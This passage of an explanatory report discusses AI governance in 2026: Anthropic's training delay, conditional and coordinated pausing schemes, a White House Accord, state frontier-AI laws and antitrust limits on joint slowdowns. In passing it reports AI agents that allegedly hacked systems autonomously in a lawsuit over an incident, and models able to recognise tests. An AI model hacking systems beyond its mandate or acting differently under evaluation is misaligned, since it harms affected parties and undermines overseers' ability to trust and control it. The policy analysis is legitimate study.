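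Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not in response to a security incident, and that it would extend the delay if necessary. The company announced the delay eleven days after a share listing that raised $81 billion, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest on record. Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object if safety measures reduce its sales.

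Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a promise. The November delay is consistent with that prediction, since Amodei presents it as a new decision to meet a higher standard. It also shows that a company can accept a costly delay without having promised to. But outsiders and rivals can't count on such decisions when they make their own plans.

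Many critics thought the steps were too small. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. The estimates of a few days to a few weeks of delay support this criticism. They do less to undermine Amodei's description of the 14-day wait as an experiment, since even a short wait can show whether researchers find ways around the rule.

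Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. A reply suggested that someone inside would expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing the company's training plans before the decision with what it did afterwards.

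One step may also weaken another. If Anthropic doesn't release a model, its researchers can start using it after 14 days while the public still has no access, which removes one advantage of a waiting period.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can avoid choosing between going first and doing nothing by making a conditional commitment. An appendix to Anthropic's current policy contains three, and the first two apply to models above the automated-research threshold:

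- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.
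- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Restraint is hardest in that situation, which will probably be common because leads are so short. The second promise also requires a lot of evidence. If each of four competitors had an independent 60% chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four did would be only 13%, and Anthropic might not be able to find out. The third promise covers improvements that take few resources to copy, which are the most likely to spread without it.

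A pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed can lead more developers to follow a norm than one developer going first. Suppose five developers differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will. The first will follow it alone, the second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three and the fifth needs four. If each waits to see what the others do, only the first starts. Now suppose they can sign a pledge that binds nobody until it has three signatures. The first three can all sign without any risk of being bound before enough others are. Once they comply, the fourth joins, and then the fifth.

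A pledge that takes effect only once enough developers sign solves the problem of who moves first, but developers would still be tempted to cheat afterwards, so it would need monitoring and a penalty. The threshold also has to depend on which developers sign, not just how many, because three signatures from the weakest developers would not make it safe for the leader to slow down. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. For AI, the equivalent would be a share of frontier development or a list of named companies.

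A developer or a country can also go first for a limited time. The pause that Lifland favours is partly meant to show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A time limit reduces the loss if nobody follows, but a rival that knows the limit may wait it out.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a fuller scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

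1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers are told, and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put suitable safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is the main difference from Anthropic's original policy. A developer that reports a dangerous result no longer gives its rivals a lead, because they have to stop too. This should reduce the pressure on staff to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

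Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they appoint a single auditor for all of their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Part of the third version already exists, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company has agreed to pause because of what METR finds at the other.

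The scheme depends heavily on the tests. Anthropic spent months unable to say whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, and several companies with different commercial interests would probably find it harder to agree on an answer. False alarms are also more disruptive when each one stops every developer. If five developers each test two models a year and every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one unnecessary pause a year. Developers might respond by choosing tests that models rarely fail.

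They would also have to decide which work counts as related. A narrow definition lets rivals continue nearly the same research under another name, while a broad one could halt work at a company whose models don't have the dangerous capability. To tell the other developers what to stop, the one that found the danger might have to reveal how its model acquired the capability, which could help a less careful company reproduce it. A developer outside the scheme could catch up by continuing to work while the others stopped.

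Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising, but they single out competition law as an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to stop work can look like a cartel.

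## When does law work better than a shared code?

Rival developers who agree to stop work may break competition law, but a government can order all of them to stop. A law can also bind developers that never agreed to it and punish those that cheat. Companies can adopt a code much faster, though, and the people who write it usually know the technology better than legislators do.

Most of the dispute is about six criteria: whether a rule applies to unwilling developers, what happens to those that break it, how quickly people can adopt and revise it, how much its writers know about the technology, how easily the industry can influence it, and whether it works across borders. The United States now has both a code and laws for the same companies. The federal government chose a code in September 2026, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws.

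### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, and one of the pages holds the signatures. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

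1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
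4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people responsible for the other three layers and receives their reports.

Apart from the point about hacking, the four layers specify who checks a company's controls but don't specify how safe a model has to be. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The Accord had no dates. In early December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists them:

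- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company can therefore meet the December deadline with a new team, a signed contract and a published plan. The auditor may arrive a month before any audit standards exist, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

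The Accord has no penalties either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. That omission matters because laws against deception can give a public promise some legal force. If a listed company falsely told investors that an auditor had approved its controls, regulators and shareholders could sue. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that openly abandoned the Accord would face little legal risk under them.

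Supporters see the Accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start", and the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thinks the Accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. But Robin Jia is sceptical of relying so much on self-policing, and points to the summer's hacking incidents as a sign of what more capable models could do. Other critics found the wording too vague.

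The companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to, so the Accord adds less than it appears to. It could have more effect on a signatory that has never let outsiders examine its controls.

### Four laws for the same companies

The table shows the main state and European rules. Several of the laws identify the largest models by the number of operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs during training.

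| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
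| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

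*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The law's audits and the Accord's cover similar ground, so an auditor hired this December could later do the legally required audit as well. A company could legally dismiss the auditor in 2027 but not in 2028.

These laws have had little time to produce an enforcement record, but early disputes suggest that breaches will be hard to prove. In the dispute over wording described earlier, the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's own framework required. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, so even a watchdog with a strong case has to persuade that office to act.

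Private lawsuits may move faster. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs are suing under a California computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by saying its agents acted autonomously. Such lawsuits need no new regulator, but they usually come after someone has been harmed, and they would be of little use after a catastrophe that killed most possible plaintiffs.

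### Unwilling developers and the size of the fine

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Both had signed the 2023 commitments. They can ignore the Accord without breaking a promise, but a state law covers any company that fits its definition.

Legal definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had $500 million in revenue, and it would have to report critical incidents but would not need a safety framework. A threshold based on computing power also misses efficient models. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3, its December 2024 model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's.

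Whether a law changes the behaviour of the companies it covers depends on the penalties for breaking it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine that developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion, and order it to withdraw a model from the market.

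A small fine can be enough to enforce a cheap duty such as publishing a framework, especially since a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. But a small fine would do almost nothing to enforce a limit on pace. In the earlier illustration, a waiting period cost a company $5 billion. If regulators had a 50% chance of proving a breach, the fine would need to exceed $10 billion to remove the incentive to cheat. The EU's maximum fine is less than a sixth of that.

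A government can require approval before release instead of relying on enormous fines. A company that skipped the required tests could not sell the model, so it would lose the revenue that made cheating attractive. Approval works less well for AI that a company uses only in its own research, because there is no sale to block. A regulator would need an embedded evaluator or access to the company's records even to learn that the model was in use.

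A law can bind even the last developer that refuses to adopt a shared code. This matters much more for a weakest-link norm, such as safeguards against misuse, than for a proportional one. In some models, voluntary commitments work better than a rule for everyone, but those models assume that an accident harms only the company that took the risk.

### How quickly each can change

Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. Legislation usually takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and more than five years passed before it could fine developers of general-purpose models.

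California was much quicker. Its legislature received SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The Accord took about a week to write, but its signatories didn't set deadlines until December and have until the end of January to adopt minimum standards. The two differ by about eight months in the time from first proposal to first binding or agreed standard.

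Easy revision helps only when the revisions are improvements. Developers have used the flexibility of their own safety policies to correct bad thresholds, but also to drop promises that were about to become burdensome. A slow legislature makes rules harder to drop for that reason, but it also leaves mistakes in place, such as a computing threshold that no longer identifies the most dangerous models.

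Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the purpose in the statute and leaving the details to an agency. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new act, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year. But agencies can fall behind too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

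### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Trump defended self-policing partly by telling reporters that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. Developers do know far more about their own models than any government does. They know, for example, which tests a model can recognise as tests and which safeguards users have learned to evade.

Knowing about a risk does not prevent harm if the people who know cannot slow a launch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face incident, and that executives pressed for faster testing. A government needs less expertise to find and understand such warnings than to build a model. It can hire specialists, license private testers or require companies to give evaluators access.

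The US government has so far mostly asked developers for access to their models rather than requiring it. An executive order that Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Even 30 days could help people who defend power grids or hospitals, but a developer in a hurry may decline.

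### Who shapes the rules?

A company that helps write its own rules tends to favour duties it already meets. Stan reports an unusually direct example, in which Zuckerberg drafted the Accord a year after Meta had refused to sign the EU's broader code. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

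Legislation is vulnerable to the same influence. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign a version with fines a tenth as large and no such ban.

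Anyone can compare the drafts of the RAISE Act and ask legislators why they accepted the changes, but the negotiations over the Accord left no comparable public record. Governments can be secretive too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish the framework it uses to review frontier models, so that Congress can consult it while considering legislation.

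### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine a code with a law. A large developer uses its technical knowledge to write its own safety framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called this approach "enforced self-regulation" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

A law that fines developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises ten weeks of outside testing before each release and another promises two. If both test for four weeks, only the one that promised ten weeks has broken the law.

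SB 53 requires each framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company sets risk thresholds and protects model weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for those thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

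Annual audits like those Illinois will require make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but they don't make the framework stricter. Legislators could make it stricter by setting minimum standards while letting companies choose how to meet them.

The EU comes closer to this. The AI Act sets the duties, and its Code of Practice describes one accepted way of meeting them. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies. This gives companies a reason to sign that the Accord doesn't offer, and it helps explain why xAI signed the safety and security chapter but rejected the rest.

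The arrangement also limits how far companies can weaken the rules by withdrawing. Even if every signatory left the Code of Practice, the AI Act would still apply, whereas nothing would remain of the Accord without its signatories.

### When the threat of law produces a code

Companies sometimes adopt a code because they expect a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens can campaign for regulation, but campaigning takes time and money. Companies move first, and if they voluntarily do enough, citizens decide that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

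Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 points to the public and getting it passed would take 4 points' worth of effort. Campaigning for the law would bring a net gain of 6, so a code worth slightly more than 6 would leave the public a little better off than campaigning would. That is enough to prevent the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

Companies have to offer a stronger code when the threat of a law is stronger. If campaigning took 1 point of effort, the code would have to be worth 9. If the law had a 50% chance of passing, the expected gain from the original campaign would fall to 1 point, and a code worth slightly more than 1 would be enough. If campaigning took more than 10 points of effort, companies would have no reason to offer anything.

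Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut their releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, and found that companies cut releases more in states where membership was higher. Membership might also reflect customers or employees who care about pollution, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the threat. It does fit the wider record, in which codes tend to follow disasters and public anger.

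The model also assumes that companies keep their word. If the public thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, a code would have to be worth 12 points if companies kept it, more than the law itself, to be worth 6 in practice. Companies kept the 2023 White House commitments unevenly, so campaigners have reason to discount a new code in this way.

The Accord followed a summer of hacking incidents, but the threat of a federal law was weak. Trump opposed one, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to the theory, companies facing a weak threat of law should offer a modest code, and these companies did. The same pattern would appear if the administration believed that self-policing works better, so the timing can't show that the companies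 were trying to prevent a law.

Duball calls the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation while Congress is deadlocked. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI principles and legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. The Accord will have displaced a law if legislators keep citing it as a reason to wait, but it will have served as a draft if they base a bill on its auditors and board committees. Campaigners can make such a bill more likely by continuing to press for a law after companies have signed.

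### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree on a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rivals to produce less is a classic violation, because it usually raises prices and removes choice. If five developers agreed not to train larger models for six months, their customers could argue that this was such an agreement.

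A joint pause by developers may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the cheapest bidders would cut corners and produce dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that under the Sherman Act an industry may not decide for itself that competition is unsafe. Developers who justified a joint pause by the dangers of racing would be making a very similar argument.

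European law forbids such agreements too, but exempts some that bring technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit and competition remains. Regulators are wary of technical cooperation that reduces competition over quality. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

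The antitrust risk varies widely by norm. Agreements to publish risk reports, report incidents or hire auditors leave companies free to compete, so they carry little risk. Waiting periods, caps on computing power and pauses carry more because they restrict what companies produce. Conditional commitments fall in between. A developer is free to slow down on its own, but if it publicly offers to do so on condition that its rivals do the same, a regulator could see the offer as an invitation to collude.

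A government can remove the obstacle in several ways:

- **A direct order.** If a law requires every developer to wait, nobody has made an agreement.
- **A statutory exemption.** Congress can allow companies to cooperate on stated safety measures.
- **A supervised agreement.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and monitors. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.
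- **Advance guidance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may state whether it currently intends to challenge it.

The Accord doesn't restrict output, and its meetings on standards resemble ordinary industry cooperation. If those meetings turned into talks about delaying models, the president's signature would not automatically protect the companies from antitrust law. But companies may ask Congress to slow them all down, because US law protects petitions to the government even when competitors make them together.

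Some developers may be exaggerating the legal risk to excuse their inaction. Submitting a specific plan and asking for an answer would show whether they are. If the answer were no, supporters of a shared waiting period would have to seek legislation, even if the companies were willing to wait.

### What the developers propose

Amodei wants Congress to build a law on five principles. Existing rules already contain parts of the first three, while the last two would be new:

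- **Risk assessment requirements.** SB 53 and the AI Act already have versions of these, and Anthropic has long supported them for models that companies sell.
- **Testing and auditing.** Agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block a dangerous release. The Accord gives its auditors no such power.
- **Embedded evaluators.** A law could make compulsory the access that Anthropic and OpenAI now grant on their own terms.
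- **Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems build ever better successors without meaningful human involvement. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days belongs here.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours holding back models whose capabilities have outrun their safety and security.

OpenAI's proposals have changed over time. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and test whether they met safety standards. They also raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow. In March 2025 the company instead asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, with relief from state AI laws for companies that joined. By September 2026 Altman was describing restraint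 as something OpenAI already practised. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying that its pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, the company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has put more emphasis on international institutions. In early 2025 he suggested a joint research centre for the final steps towards AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a separate body to monitor unsafe projects elsewhere. A third organisation, involving many countries, would help decide how people use the technology.

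If every major country took part, Hassabis's plan would cover more of the world's AI development than Amodei's, but it would need competing governments to agree. Amodei's law has a better chance of taking effect because Congress could pass it without waiting for other countries, though foreign developers could continue at full speed.

The value of any federal law also depends on what it replaces. Some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, and OpenAI's 2025 proposal would also have limited the reach of those laws. A weak national law that cancelled the Illinois audits and California's incident reports could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. A single national rule would still be simpler for companies than several partly overlapping state ones, so the best test of a federal bill is whether it is at least as strict as the state laws it removes.

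### Objections to both approaches

Many critics think the industry should have no part in setting its own limits. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. This objection applies to both SB 53 and the Accord, since both let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. It is also a reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely. Anthropic already does some of what it asks Congress to require, so a law could burden its rivals more than it burdens Anthropic.

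AI developers could propose tests and safeguards while elected governments decide how much risk the public should bear. This would be more practical than excluding developers altogether, which would lose most of the available expertise. Publishing what each developer asked for would make it easier to see whose interests a rule serves.

Others doubt that any statute can keep up with AI. Johnson's remark about obsolete principles is one version of this argument. The argument is strongest against detailed technical rules and weakest against duties that don't depend on how a model works. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours would make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for those of 2026. A nine-month waiting period might not, because the right length depends on how fast models are improving. A law that set a waiting period would need an agency with the power to change its length,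 and some protection against companies lobbying the agency to eliminate it.

National laws also have limited reach abroad. The AI Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, but it has no power over a laboratory that sells nothing there. If such a laboratory publishes its model's weights, Europeans can still download them. A regulator could act against companies that host the model or build products on it, but it could not remove every copy.

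Codes cross borders more easily than laws, since a company in any country can sign one. Three Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments, but none published the promised framework. Limits on the pace of AI development are the hardest case for both approaches, because no American statute or code can slow a laboratory in China. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said the US had little reason to cooperate further while it was ahead.

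If that changed, a domestic law enforced by inspectors would make an American offer much more credible. Signatories of the Accord can leave whenever they like, so without one, a US negotiator who promised China that American companies would wait 90 days before using each new model in research would be relying on the companies' goodwill.
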